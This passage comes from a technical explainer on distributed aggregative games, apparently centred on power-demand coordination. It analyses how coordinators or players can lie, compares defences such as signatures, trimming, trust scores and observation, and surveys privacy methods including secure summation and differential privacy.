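Digital signatures are the easiest defence to add. If the coordinator signs each broadcast together with the round number, an attacker on the network can't change a price or pass off an old one as new. A compromised coordinator can still lie, but if it signs different averages for different players, they can prove it by comparing the messages they received.

Replication also protects against a compromised machine. Two coordinators are enough to survive the crash of one. With three, each player can use the median of the averages it receives, so if two coordinators send 2 and the third sends 0.5, the player uses 2. In general, withstanding f dishonest coordinators this way takes 2f + 1 in total. If the coordinators must first agree on which reports to count, over a network with unpredictable delays, 3f + 1 are needed.

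For 20 players, using three coordinators instead of one raises the traffic from 40 messages per round to 120. Ten rounds then take 1,200 messages, far fewer than the 33,560 that the ring needs. Making the coordinators fail independently is harder, because the same attack may compromise all three if they run the same software on the same company's servers.

Players can also check a single coordinator's arithmetic. Suppose each player picks a random number r_i and publishes a commitment C_i = g^{x_i}h^{r_i}, where g and h are public elements of a suitable group. The commitment hides x_i but prevents the player from changing it later. Multiplying all the commitments gives g^{Σx_i}h^{Σr_i}, so anyone can verify the total once the coordinator reveals the two sums.

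Using commitments to check the coordinator's sum requires that actions be rounded to whole multiples of some unit and that every player see the same list of commitments. With 10,000 players and 32 bytes per commitment, the list takes 320 kilobytes per round, compared with a few bytes for the average alone. The check proves that the coordinator added the reports correctly, but not that the reports were true.

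Plausibility checks are very easy to run but catch fewer false broadcasts. If the players' actions must lie between −10 and 10, an average of 50 is clearly false, but a false average of 1.5 looks reasonable. A sudden jump might raise suspicion, but the attacker can avoid one by increasing the error by 0.01 per round for 150 rounds. Players can check the broadcast better once they act on the result. If it implied a price of 6 per unit and they are billed 12, they can tell it was false.

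An attacker may also falsify these measurements. *Benefits and Cyber-Vulnerability of Demand Response System in Real-Time Grid Operations* (Tuo and Ramesh, 2020) simulates an attacker who sends false demand-response signals and alters load readings to hide the effect. The attack causes significant line overloads on a standard 24-bus test grid.

Even so, forcing an attacker to stay inconspicuous can limit the damage. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studies industrial plants that schedule production using manipulated price forecasts. When the changes are small enough that a person would struggle to detect them, the plants keep about 90% of the financial advantage of flexible operation. The damage depends on the direction of the changes as well as their size, as it does with the false averages in the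 four-player game.

Finally, the players can keep links to their neighbours in reserve and, while the coordinator is running, use them to average their actions and check the broadcast against the result. When the actions are (1, 2, 4, 5), neighbour averaging gives 3, which shows that the broadcast value of 1.5 is false. The check adds eight messages per round on the four-player ring, and a larger ring needs many more rounds to produce a reliable average.

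If the coordinator fails, the players can switch to tracking over the same links, but they must start their estimates from their own current actions. If they instead start from the last broadcast value, 1.5, their estimates sum to 6 while their actions sum to 12. Tracking preserves that error, so the players stay at (1, 2, 4, 5) even though the attacker is gone.

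## What can one dishonest player do under each design?

A player may also send false messages because its meter is broken, an attacker has taken over its software, or its owner wants to pay less. The right defence depends on the cause. A broken meter doesn't adapt to countermeasures. Removing the gain from lying is enough to stop a self-interested player, but a malicious one may accept a higher cost to hurt the others. A Byzantine player is one that may send any messages, which covers all three cases.

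Some players tell the truth but don't follow the algorithm. Shakarami and colleagues model such deviations as bounded disturbances. They mention "stubborn" players, who don't fully obey the update rule, and players with bounded rationality, whose decisions are only roughly optimal. Suppose player 4 in the four-player game insists on drawing 5 units and reports this truthfully. Under either design, the others settle at (−0.2, 0.8, 2.8), their best response to a player that draws 5. The average rises only from 2 to 2.1 because everyone still knows the true average.

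### A false report to a coordinator

Suppose all actions must lie between −10 and 10, and the coordinator rejects reports outside this range. Player 4's report r counts for a quarter of the average, so if the other reports stay the same, changing r can move the broadcast by at most 20/4 = 5. In general, one liar can move the average by at most the width of the permitted range divided by N, which is 0.05 with 400 players.

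The lasting effect is smaller, because the honest players respond to the broadcast. If the coordinator broadcasts a, honest player i settles where 2x_i + 4a = b_i, so x_i = b_i/2 − 2a. The three honest players then draw 16 − 6a in total. The broadcast is the average of their actions and r, so

4a = 16 − 6a + r, which gives a = 1.6 + r/10.

The true report, r = 4, gives a final broadcast of a = 2. Player 4 can move this broadcast by lying, but only between 0.6 and 2.6. The honest players end up at (2.8, 3.8, 5.8) when the broadcast is 0.6 and at (−1.2, −0.2, 1.8) when it is 2.6. Player 4 has to lie in every round to keep them there, because each report replaces the last one.

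### A false estimate among neighbours

Under plain tracking, a liar has much more power. Suppose player 4 on the ring ignores its neighbours and sends the estimate 1 in every round. Once the honest players' actions stop changing, their estimates must satisfy

v_1 = ½v_1 + ¼v_2 + ¼ · 1

v_2 = ½v_2 + ¼v_1 + ¼v_3

v_3 = ½v_3 + ¼v_2 + ¼ · 1.

The first and third equations give v_1 = v_3, the second then gives v_2 = v_1, and the first then gives v_1 = v_2 = v_3 = 1. The honest players therefore solve 2x_i + 4 = b_i and play (2, 3, 5) instead of (0, 1, 3).

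The same happens on any connected network. An honest player's estimate can't stay above all its neighbours' estimates or below all of them, so the estimates can settle only at the liar's value. Adding players slows convergence but doesn't change the final value. With a step of ¼, the honest players' distance from that value shrinks a thousandfold in about 133 rounds on the four-player ring and 3,360 on the 20-player ring.

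*Distributed Aggregative Games on Graphs in Adversarial Environments* (Kiumarsi and Başar, 2018) proves this result for a continuous-time method. Like the method of Shakarami and colleagues, this one recovers from an isolated forged message but not from a player that keeps repeating a false value.

Neighbours might notice an estimate that never changes. Kiumarsi and Başar point out that a liar can avoid being noticed by moving its estimate towards the intended value in ever smaller steps. Several liars can also agree on a value, so that their estimates appear to converge normally. If they send different constant values instead, the honest players' estimates end up spread between those values, and some players overestimate the price while others underestimate it. A liar that sends an oscillating value can stop the group from settling.

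Kiumarsi and Başar simulated five electricity users estimating their total consumption, which was below 200 without an attack. When one compromised user always sent 500 as its estimate, all the estimates converged to 500 and the others changed their consumption in response to a false price. When a stubborn user instead fixed its own consumption at 30 but sent honest estimates, everyone still found the true total and the others' consumption hardly changed. Kiumarsi and Başar conclude that a compromised player does much more harm than a stubborn one, but they offer no defence.

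A player can also do lasting damage with a single lie. If player 4 once adds a false change in action of −6 to its estimate, the estimates sum to 6 less than the actions, so every estimate ends up 6/4 = 1.5 below the true average. This is the same permanent error that a forged message can cause, and the players again settle at (1, 2, 4, 5).

### Does it pay to tell the truth?

Gadjov and Pavel (2021), in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, explain why self-interested players may lie. A player needs correct beliefs about the others to minimise its own cost, but it does not need to send true messages itself. If a false message makes the others act in its favour, a rational player will send it.

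With a coordinator, player 4 gains by exaggerating. If it reports 10, the others cut back to a total of 0.4, and player 4 does best by actually drawing 5.2. Its cost falls from −24 to about −40.6. Players 1 and 2 lose 3.6 and 2.4, while player 3 breaks even because the lower price makes up for its smaller draw. A net seller of power would under-report instead, to raise the price. If everyone exaggerates to the limit, the broadcast is always 10 and carries no information.

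The gain depends on player 4 drawing a different amount from the one it reported. If a meter checks the final report and player 4 must draw that amount, its best report is 5.33, which lowers its cost only to −25.6. The report is then truthful and commits player 4 to drawing more than its equilibrium share. The gain also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 copies of each player and no meter, the same exaggeration by one player lowers its cost by about 0.9%, compared with 69% in the four-player game. Players in a large fleet therefore have little reason to misreport to a coordinator, and with metering the same is true even in a small fleet.

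Under plain tracking, the liar's gain doesn't have to shrink as the group grows. If player 4 always sends the estimate s, the honest players draw 16 − 6s in total. Player 4's best response is then 2s, at a cost of −6s². Sending 1 raises its cost from −24 to −6, so only a faulty or malicious player would do that. Sending 4 lowers its cost to −96, because the other players then sell power.

Player 4 can gain a lot from a single lie. If it adds a false change of +6 and corrects for the lie in its own calculations, its cost falls to about −45, and it gains as much as if it controlled the coordinator and overstated the average by 1.5 to everyone else. A meter can't expose such a lie directly because an estimate mixes information from many players, whereas a report to a coordinator describes a player's own draw, which a meter can measure.

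*Equilibrium analysis of distributed aggregative game with misinformation* (Yuan, Cheng and Ma, 2024) studies a lie that leaves the total of the estimates correct. The deceiver adds θ to the estimate it sends, then subtracts from its own estimate the total error this adds to the other players' estimates. On the four-player ring, player 4 sends its estimate plus θ to players 1 and 3, who each give it weight ¼, so player 4 subtracts θ/2 from its own estimate in each round. The honest players then overestimate the average by θ/4, and player 4 underestimates it by 3θ/4.

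With θ = 8/3, play settles at (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3, 8). The average is still 2, so total demand looks normal, but player 4's cost falls to −32. If player 4 follows the published rule and acts on its own shifted estimate, the lie lowers its cost for any θ between 0 and 16/3. For larger θ, player 4 draws so much that its cost rises above −24.

In Yuan and colleagues' model, the players also have mistaken beliefs about one another's costs, and only the deceiver knows this. The deceiver does not want the others to question their beliefs. Yuan and colleagues therefore measure how much any player thinks it could gain by deviating, given its beliefs about the game. Their upper bound on this apparent gain grows with the size of the lie, so a cautious deceiver keeps θ small.

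For games with quadratic costs, Yuan and colleagues derive a condition under which lying lowers a player's cost and a formula for the best lie. In an example with five energy users, a range of lies lowered the deceiver's cost. They compare this cost with the deceiver's cost at the equilibrium it believes in, so part of the gain may come from its mistaken beliefs.

### Discarding extreme values

A coordinator can protect the average against f liars by dropping the f highest and f lowest reports and averaging the rest. The result always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. With four players and f = 1, it is the average of the middle two reports, which is also the median.

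If player 4 reports 10, the coordinator drops this report along with player 1's and averages those of players 2 and 3. It broadcasts a = ½(5 − 2a + 7 − 2a) = 6 − 2a, so a = 2 and the honest players stay at (0, 1, 3). If player 4 reports −10 instead, the coordinator averages the reports of players 1 and 2, and a falls to 1.5. The possible range of a has therefore narrowed from 0.6–2.6 to 1.5–2.

Player 4 no longer gains by exaggerating, because its honest report was already the highest. Player 3 still gains by reporting 10, which lowers its cost by 3.2, compared with 15.5 when the coordinator uses the plain average.

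Discarding extreme values can also mislead players when all of them are honest. In the four-player game, the middle two reports happen to have the same average as all four. If player 4 instead runs a small factory and values power at 28 per unit rather than 16, the equilibrium becomes (−1, 0, 2, 9), with an average of 2.5. The coordinator discards the factory's report as if it were false and continues to broadcast 2. The players settle at (0, 1, 3, 10) and expect a price of 8 per unit, but the true average is 3.5 and they pay 14 per unit.

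In a large fleet, this bias can easily exceed the error caused by one lie. One liar among 400 players can move the plain average by at most 0.05, so checking that reports are within the permitted range may be enough. Trimming makes more sense when there may be many liars, since 40 could move the average by 2.

Neighbours can apply the same kind of filter to their estimates, but the bias remains. Ordinary tracking relies on the sum of the estimates being conserved, and the filter changes that sum. Suppose all four players talk to one another and hold their actions fixed at (−1, 0, 2, 9). Each discards the highest estimate above its own and the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own. After one round, the estimates are (⅓, 1, 1, 3⅔), and their mean has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5. With more rounds, all four estimates converge to 1.

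Gadjov and Pavel describe a similar problem in distributed optimisation, where filtering methods generally miss the true optimum. A dishonest participant's messages look the same as those of an honest participant with an unusual but valid cost function, so no filter can reliably tell the two apart.

*Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) combines tracking with robust aggregation in games that change over time and have shared constraints. The honest players don't know how many players are dishonest or which ones. Under certain conditions, adapted measures of excess cost and constraint violation, averaged over the rounds, tend to zero in expectation. This is a weaker guarantee than convergence to a particular equilibrium.

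### Filtering claims about each player

Filtering works better when all honest messages should agree. Gadjov and Pavel achieve this by having players estimate everyone's actions instead of an aggregate. Players may draw very different amounts of power, but player 4's power draw has only one true value, so honest estimates of it should agree.

Their method also assumes that players can observe some actions directly, without relying on messages. A robot, for example, can see where nearby robots are. Suppose each honest player has at most D dishonest neighbours. In each round, a player:

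1. receives its neighbours' estimates of every player's action
2. uses the true value for any action it can see
3. for every other action, discards up to D of the highest estimates above its own and up to D of the lowest below its own
4. averages the remaining estimates with its own
5. takes a gradient step using the resulting list of actions.

Suppose player 4 draws 4 units but claims to draw 10, and players 1 and 3 can see the truth. Player 2 can't, and currently guesses that player 4 draws 2. It receives the values 4, 4 and 10, discards 10, and averages the other two with its own guess to get 3.33. In the next round it gets 3.78, and the error keeps shrinking by two thirds each round. A subtler claim of 3.5 also fails, because player 2's guess eventually rises above 3.5, after which player 2 discards the claim as the lowest value.

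Each honest player needs at least 2D + 1 neighbours, so that honest neighbours outnumber dishonest ones. Even one dishonest player raises this minimum to three, but each player in the ring has only two neighbours.

A dishonest player can still corrupt information even when every player has enough neighbours. In an example from Gadjov and Pavel, every player has at least three neighbours, but information about player 7 can reach players 1, 2 and 3 only through a dishonest player 4, which can change it. They therefore add a condition that they call (2D + 1)-information robustness. For every group smaller than the whole network that contains player i and everyone who can see its action, some player outside the group must receive messages from at least 2D + 1 of its members. That player may discard up to 2D messages, but at least one remains, so information about player i can spread to one more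 player. Repeating the argument shows that it can reach the whole network.

In the four-player game with one liar, every player must exchange messages with all the others, and each player's action must be visible to at least two others. Each round then requires sending 48 numbers, compared with 8 when a coordinator collects one report from each player and sends each of them the average.

Gadjov and Pavel prove convergence to the exact Nash equilibrium of all the players, including the dishonest ones. The theorem requires a strongly monotone and Lipschitz F, no limits on actions and a small enough step size. It also assumes that dishonest players take the same kind of gradient step as everyone else and base it on true information. That assumption fits liars who want to minimise their own costs, but not an attacker who also chooses its actions to cause harm. The step-size formula is extremely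 conservative, allowing only steps below a hundred-millionth in the four-player game.

The method was tested on 96 simulated robots trying to move into a formation, 12 of which added random noise to their messages. With a step of 1/40, the robots approached the equilibrium. The test was fairly mild, because the noise averaged zero, while a strategic liar would push consistently in one direction. The game also wasn't aggregative, since each robot's cost depended on the positions of particular neighbours as well as the average.

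### Learning whom to trust

Guo and colleagues identify malicious players using evidence other than the content of their messages. Each time a player receives a message, it also gets a trust score between 0 and 1, based for example on characteristics of the wireless signal. The scores are noisy, but they average above ½ for honest neighbours and below ½ for malicious ones.

Each player adds up (score − ½) for each neighbour and ignores that neighbour's messages whenever the total is negative. If the average score differs from ½ by E, the probability of misjudging a neighbour after n scores is at most e^(−2E²n). With E = 0.1, about 230 scores are enough to bring this probability below 1%.

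Ignoring a liar doesn't undo the errors it has already caused, because tracking preserves them. So whenever a player changes its mind about whether to trust a neighbour, it starts a countdown from the total number of players and passes it through the network. Players keep resetting their actions and estimates to their starting values until the countdown ends. They also record when they last had news of each player, so they know who is still taking part.

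Guo and colleagues prove that, with probability one, every player eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly. With suitable shrinking steps and enough rounds of averaging per step, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium then falls to zero. With constant steps, they prove only that the players end up near it. The game must be strongly monotone, and each player's set of permitted actions must be bounded. Any number of players can be malicious, as long as the honest ones can reach one another without them.

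The paper also concludes that the time to classify everyone doesn't depend on the number of players. This seems too optimistic, because the bound covers a single pair and a larger network has more pairs to misjudge. For 1,000 pairs with E = 0.1, the summed bounds put the chance of any mistake below 1% after about 580 scores per pair. The required number of scores per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, so the method could still work in large networks.

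In a simulation with eight hybrid cars and two malicious players, the players at first made several mistakes about which players to trust. Player 1 wrongly distrusted player 3 in round 2 and corrected this in round 3. Player 3 switched between trusting and distrusting a malicious neighbour five times before settling in round 20. Averaged over 2,000 runs, the error became small.

The simulation draws its trust scores from fixed probability distributions, so it doesn't show how well real signals would reveal a liar. Signal characteristics can help expose a device that impersonates another, but a genuine device whose owner lies about its consumption may look normal. A malicious player could also behave well long enough to build up a high trust total, then start lying. Guo and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive player for future work.

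Their target also differs from Gadjov and Pavel's, because it is the equilibrium among the honest players only. If players 1 to 3 exclude player 4, they settle at (0.8, 1.8, 3.8) and expect a price of 6.4. If player 4 is still connected to the power line, it will draw 3.2 units, and everyone will pay 9.6. Exclusion raises player 4's cost from −24 to about −15.4, because the others draw more. The threat of exclusion could deter self-interested lying, but only if the trust scores can detect the lying.

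### Using the same defences with a coordinator

A coordinator could also use trust scores, and it wouldn't need to restart the search after excluding a player. It would leave that player out of the next sum.

The coordinator could also use direct observations, with less communication than the neighbours need. Suppose two other players can see each player's action in the four-player game, and everyone reports its own action and those it sees. The coordinator has three claims about each action, takes the median of each set of three, and averages the four medians. A single liar contributes at most one claim to each set, so the average is exact, and an honest factory keeps its full weight. This takes 16 numbers per round, a third of what Gadjov and Pavel's method needs.

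The table compares the defences when player 4 is the only liar and the correct average is 2.

| Design and defence | Average that honest players respond to | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, range check | 0.6 to 2.6 | Known limits on actions |
| Coordinator, middle two reports | 1.5 to 2 | Honest reports without large outliers |
| Coordinator, three claims per action | 2 | Two observers for each player |
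| Neighbours, plain tracking | Any value | No defence |
| Neighbours, Gadjov and Pavel | 2 | Two observers for each player, and messages between all players |
| Neighbours, Guo and colleagues | 1.6, with player 4 counted as zero | Informative trust scores |

With D liars, the coordinator needs 2D + 1 claims about each action, so each player needs 2D observers. If the coordinator has a trusted meter on each player's connection, it needs no observers.

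## Who learns what about the players?

Defences against players who lie often require close inspection of every player, which honest players may not want. A charging plan shows when a car's owner is at home, and a firm's output gives clues about its costs. Wang and Nedić (2024) note in *Differentially-private Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games with Guaranteed Convergence* that competing firms have good reason to hide their cost functions, and that California's privacy law forbids disclosing drivers' movements. In the four-player game, the private number is b_i, the value of a unit of power to player i.

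### What a few reports reveal

With a coordinator and a step of ¼, player i replaces x_i with ½x_i − x̄ + ¼b_i. Player 3 reports 2.25 after the second round, receives the average 1.5 and then reports 3.125. Anyone who knows these three numbers and the update rule can solve for b_3:

b_3 = 4 × (3.125 − ½ × 2.25 + 1.5) = 14.

Keeping the step size secret only delays this. Every update has the form px_i + qx̄ + r, so the observer can find p, q and r from four successive reports and the averages between them. Player 3's reports of 0, 3.5, 2.25 and 3.125, with the averages 0, 3 and 1.5, give p = ½, q = −1 and r = 3.5. The price rule is public, so the observer knows that q is −4 times the step size. The step size is then ¼, and b_3 is 3.5 divided by ¼, which is again 14.

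An observer who knows the form of the cost can work out b_i from the final action alone, because b_i = 2x_i + 4x̄ at equilibrium. Protecting the messages therefore doesn't hide b_i from the company that delivers and meters the power.

### Who sees what

| Observer | What it sees | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator that receives each action | Every action in every round | Every b_i |
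| Coordinator that receives only the sum | The total in every round | The sum of all b_i, and sometimes a newcomer's b_i |
| Neighbour in a tracking algorithm | The estimates of the players it is linked to | Often the b_i of those players |
| Eavesdropper on every link | All messages, unless the players encrypt them | The same as the best-informed recipient, or more |

The total can reveal an individual player's b_i when the group changes. Without player 4, the other three draw 6.4 units in total, and adding up their equilibrium conditions gives 5 × 6.4 = 32 for the sum of their b_i. When player 4 joins, the total rises to 8 and the same calculation gives 6 × 8 = 48, so b_4 = 48 − 32 = 16.

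Exchanging information only with neighbours is not private by default either. Under plain tracking with a step of ¼, player i changes its action from x_i to ½x_i − v̂_i + ¼b_i, where v̂_i is its local average. It then adds the change in its action to v̂_i. The two v̂_i terms cancel, so its new estimate is ¼b_i − ½x_i.

If everyone starts at zero, the first estimate that player 3 sends after moving is 3.5, and each neighbour can multiply it by 4 to get 14. From its next estimate, 1.75, they can then work out that its action was 3.5. Starting from a secret action doesn't prevent this, because each player's first estimate equals its first action.

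At other step sizes v̂_i doesn't cancel, and a single neighbour on the ring lacks one of the numbers used to compute it. An eavesdropper who hears everything player 3 hears can still subtract v̂_3. Encryption protects against such outsiders but not against neighbours. With a coordinator, the other players see only the average, so the coordinator is the only well-informed observer a player has to worry about.

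### Masks that cancel

The coordinator needs only sums, so the players can hide their individual reports from it. In secure summation, each pair of players agrees on a random number, then one player adds it to its report and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose three players draw 1, 3 and 4 units and do all arithmetic modulo 100. Players 1 and 2 share the mask 37, players 1 and 3 share 52, and players 2 and 3 share 85. The lower-numbered player in each pair adds the mask.

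| Player | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 37 + 52 | 90 |
| 2 | 3 − 37 + 85 | 51 |
| 3 | 4 − 52 − 85 | 67 |

The messages add up to 208, which leaves the correct total of 8. Every mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the messages contain no information about the players beyond that total. The players need new masks every round, but each pair can generate them from one shared secret. If the players share a constraint, they can mask their reports of resource use the same way.

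If a player drops out, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel. If player 3's message never arrives, the coordinator gets 90 + 51 = 141, or 41, although players 1 and 2 draw only 4. Players 1 and 2 can repair the sum by revealing the masks 52 and 85 that they shared with player 3. But if player 3's message was only late, the coordinator can then unmask it and read the action. Practical protocols therefore give each player an extra mask of its own, and the others help the coordinator remove either a player's shared masks or its own mask, never both. Ramon (2026) notes that methods based on pairwise cancellation lose much of their accuracy when participants disconnect unexpectedly.

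Collusion weakens the protection gradually. If player 2 works with the coordinator, the pair learn that players 1 and 3 draw 5 units together, but not how much each draws. If players 2 and 3 collude, they can subtract their own 7 units from the total and find player 1's action. No masking scheme can prevent this as long as the players learn the exact total.

The masks also prevent a coordinator from discarding extreme reports, which rules out some defences against false messages, but players can still verify the sum.

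Neighbours can use correlated masks without a coordinator. Gade, Winnicki and Bose (2019), in *On Privatizing Equilibrium Computation in Aggregate Games over Networks*, do this on a fixed network with two-way links. They assume an honest-but-curious adversary, which follows the algorithm but monitors several nodes. They prove that this adversary doesn't learn the other players' private information, and the equilibrium stays exact. *Statistical Privacy-Preserving Online Distributed Nash Equilibrium Tracking in Aggregative Games* extends correlated masks to games that change over time and have some corrupted players.

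Wang and Nedić object that correlated noise restricts which communication patterns the players can use. For example, if a player on a ring shares masks only with its neighbours, those two neighbours can collude to learn all of that player's masks.

### Hiding the scale

Shakarami and colleagues use no random numbers. They assume that an adversary sees every message and knows the network, the algorithm and the general form of the costs. For quadratic costs, they guarantee that this adversary can't uniquely reconstruct a player's private data, even if the other N − 1 players collude against that player.

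Player i's estimate s_i and correction ψ_i are public, and in their continuous-time method the estimate changes at the rate

−s_i + h_i x_i − Σ_j(ψ_i − ψ_j),

where h_i is the weight of player i's action in the aggregate. An eavesdropper can work out every term except h_i x_i, and therefore knows that product too. But if h_i is secret, many different players fit the same messages. Player 3, with weight 1, draws 3 units and values power at 14. A player with weight ½ that draws 6 units, values power at 28 and faces a price of 8x̄ would send exactly the same messages.

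The protection therefore depends on keeping the weight h_i secret. On a power line, every unit of power counts equally, so h_i is 1 and the eavesdropper can read the action directly. For unweighted games, Shakarami and colleagues suggest that each player store its action in private units, with x_i = p_i x̂_i for a secret p_i. This hides x̂_i, but the eavesdropper can still see the product p_i x̂_i, which is the player's actual action. Wang and Nedić similarly object that the method hides the exact parameters but reveals the relations between them.

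### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any observer can learn, whatever else the observer knows. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two games that differ only in one player's private data and for any set S of possible observations,

P(observation in S in the first game) ≤ e^ε × P(observation in S in the second game).

With ε = 0.1, changing one player's data changes the probability of any observation by at most about 10%. With ε = 10, the probability could change by a factor of 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the bound.

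The usual way to achieve this is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. If one player can change a published number by at most Δ, noise of scale ν = Δ/ε is enough. Suppose each action must lie between −10 and 10, so one player can change the total by at most 20. For ε = 1, the noise on the total has a standard deviation of about 28. The resulting error in the average is about 7 for four players, which makes the average useless, but only about 0.07 for 400 players.

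This calculation assumes that the players trust the coordinator to see their reports and add the noise. If each of the 400 players adds its own noise before reporting, the error in the average is 1.4, twenty times as large. Adding noise this way is called local differential privacy, which *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2024) recommends for players who don't trust each other. Ramon tries to narrow this gap in error with a protocol that uses correlated noise of low variance to compute a differentially private average without a central node.

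Finding an equilibrium takes more than one noisy broadcast, and repeating the broadcast causes two problems. First, noise of constant size keeps disturbing the players. If every broadcast in the four-player game contains fresh noise with standard deviation s and the step is ¼, the average action keeps fluctuating around 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.15s. A step of 1/40 reduces this to 0.19s, but the players then need about 135 rounds instead of 10 to cut their initial error a thousandfold.

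More rounds make the second problem worse, because each round reveals a little more. An observer who receives the same action 10,000 times with fresh noise can average the messages and remove 99% of the noise. Under the basic rule for combining differentially private steps, the ε values of the rounds add up to a total called the privacy budget. At 0.1 per round, 10 rounds give a budget of 1 and 135 rounds give 13.5. With infinitely many rounds at this rate, the budget is infinite, so differential privacy no longer guarantees any protection.

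*Differentially private Nash equilibrium seeking for networked aggregative games* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations with five players in which more noise leads to a larger final error. Its method keeps the privacy budget finite by shrinking the steps geometrically, but the steps then add up to a finite distance, so the players can stop short of the equilibrium. As an extreme example, if the four players start at zero with a step of ¼ and halve it each round, they stop at about (0.7, 1.4, 2.8, 3.5) even without noise.

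### A finite budget with exact convergence

Wang and Nedić keep the budget finite without stopping early. Their players gradually pay less attention to one another's messages. In round k, player i sends m_i, its estimate v_i plus Laplace noise of scale ν_k, and then updates:

x_i^new = P_i[x_i − γ_k F_i(x_i, v_i)]

v_i^new = v_i + η_k Σ_j w_ij(m_j − m_i) + x_i^new − x_i.

Here γ_k is the gradient step (λ^k in the paper), and η_k is the coupling strength between neighbours (γ^k in the paper). In the second line, player i uses its own noisy message m_i, not its true estimate. If player 3 on the ring adds noise of 8, with η_k = 1 and weights of ¼, its neighbours' estimates each rise by 2 and its own falls by 4. The noise cancels in the sum, so the mean estimate still equals the true average.

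Both γ_k and η_k shrink, but their sums must be infinite, while the sums of η_k² and γ_k²/η_k must be finite. For the noise, two more conditions pull in opposite directions:

- Σγ_k/ν_k must be finite, to limit the privacy budget. One player's private data can change its estimate in round k by at most a multiple of γ_k, so each round costs at most a multiple of γ_k/ν_k.
- Ση_k²ν_k² must be finite, to make the players converge, because noise enters the estimates only after multiplication by η_k.

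The first condition requires the noise to grow, since Σγ_k alone is infinite. The second requires the coupling to weaken faster than the noise grows. In the paper's simulation, γ_k falls roughly like 1/k and η_k like 1/k^0.9, while ν_k grows like k^0.2. Wang and Nedić prove that the players converge to the exact equilibrium with probability one in strictly monotone games with bounded actions and two-way links.

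This privacy slows convergence. For strongly monotone games, the rate given for the squared distance to the equilibrium is proportional to γ_k/η_k. With the sequences used in the simulation, this ratio falls like 1/k^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Letting η_k fall like 1/k^0.71 still meets all the conditions and reduces that factor to about 11, but lets more noise into the estimates. Stronger privacy requires faster-growing noise, which requires weaker coupling and slows convergence further.

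In 100 simulated runs of a Cournot game with 20 firms and seven markets, the method was on average about as fast as Ye and colleagues' method with the same budget, and much more accurate.

The theorem's guarantee holds against an adversary that sees all messages and knows the algorithm. It applies only to pairs of games that differ in one player's cost function, and the two versions of that function must behave the same near the equilibrium. In the four-player game, changing b_3 from 14 to 15 changes the slope of player 3's cost function everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't cover b_3.

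An eavesdropper can find b_3 if the algorithm runs long enough. Player 3's estimate always equals its action plus the sum of the corrections η_k Σ_j w_3j(m_j − m_3) so far. The eavesdropper can calculate these corrections from the messages, and they add up to −1 in the long run. Averaging many noisy messages gives x̄ = 2, so player 3's action must be 2 − (−1) = 3 and b_3 must be 14. The method doesn't hide a player's equilibrium action, though it can hide how the player's costs behave away from the equilibrium.

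Wang and Nedić also warn that a player with only one neighbour may leak information to that neighbour, and suggest local differential privacy as a remedy.

### Random timing and random rounding

Meng and Ma (2026), in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, replace the added noise with two other sources of randomness. Player i first compares its estimate with the last value it sent. If the difference is ρ, it draws a random number between a and 1 and sends a new message only if that number exceeds

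σe^(−cρ²/η_k),

where a, σ and c are fixed parameters. A larger difference makes a message more likely, but nobody can predict exactly when it will come. The player then rounds its estimate randomly to a multiple of a grid spacing d, as players do in the method of Zhao and colleagues.

The rest of the update resembles that of Wang and Nedić, including the weakening coupling. Each player compares its neighbours' last messages with its own last message, so the estimates keep the correct total.

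The adversary sees every message and notices when a player stays silent. Meng and Ma prove (0, δ_k)-differential privacy in round k, meaning the probability of any observation changes by at most δ_k. The δ_k add up over the rounds, and a total of 1 means no protection. Earlier methods based on random rounding eventually reach that total. With Meng and Ma's method, the total stays below 1 if Σγ_k²/η_k^(3/2) is finite, d is large enough and c is small enough.

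In the paper's simulation of five energy users, the players sent messages in only 7% to 9% of rounds, and an observer guessed player 1's slope much less accurately than without the protection. The paper reports δ = 0.046, but this is the value for round 1,500 alone. The formula gives higher values for nearly all earlier rounds, so their sum is far above 1 and the simulation doesn't demonstrate the long-run guarantee.

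Meng and Ma also require the two cost functions to agree near the equilibrium. Adding up the corrections reveals the equilibrium action here too.

### Telling a mediator everything

*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) takes nearly the opposite approach. Each player reports its whole cost function to a trusted mediator, which computes an approximate equilibrium and suggests an action to each player. Players may choose not to use the mediator, lie to it or ignore its suggestion.

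*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) explains that good advice to a player must depend strongly on that player's own data, so ordinary differential privacy doesn't suit this design. Joint differential privacy instead limits only how much player i's report can affect the advice to everyone else. It protects player i even if all the others pool their advice, but not if they later learn the exact total from their bills and subtract their own actions.

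The same limit makes honesty nearly optimal, since a lie hardly changes what the others do. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the mediator computes an α-approximate equilibrium with probability 1 − β, no player can gain more than α + 2(2ε + β + δ) by lying or disobeying. More noise reduces ε but increases α. If each of the n players has an influence of about 1/n on the others, balancing the two gives a bound that shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about eight times as many players.

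The mediator searches a grid of possible aggregates, which is practical only when the aggregate has few components. If the aggregate covers 24 time slots with ten possible values each, the grid has 10²⁴ points.

| Method | Adversary | What stays hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure summation | The coordinator and up to N − 2 players | Individual actions, but not the total | Extra steps when players drop out |
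| Gade and colleagues | Honest-but-curious observer of several nodes | The other players' private information | Limits on the network |
| Shakarami and colleagues | Anyone who sees all messages, or N − 1 players | The scale of a player's data | Needs secret weights |
| Wang and Nedić | Anyone who sees all messages | Costs away from the equilibrium | Slow convergence |
| Meng and Ma | Anyone who sees all messages and silences | Costs away from the equilibrium | Slow convergence |
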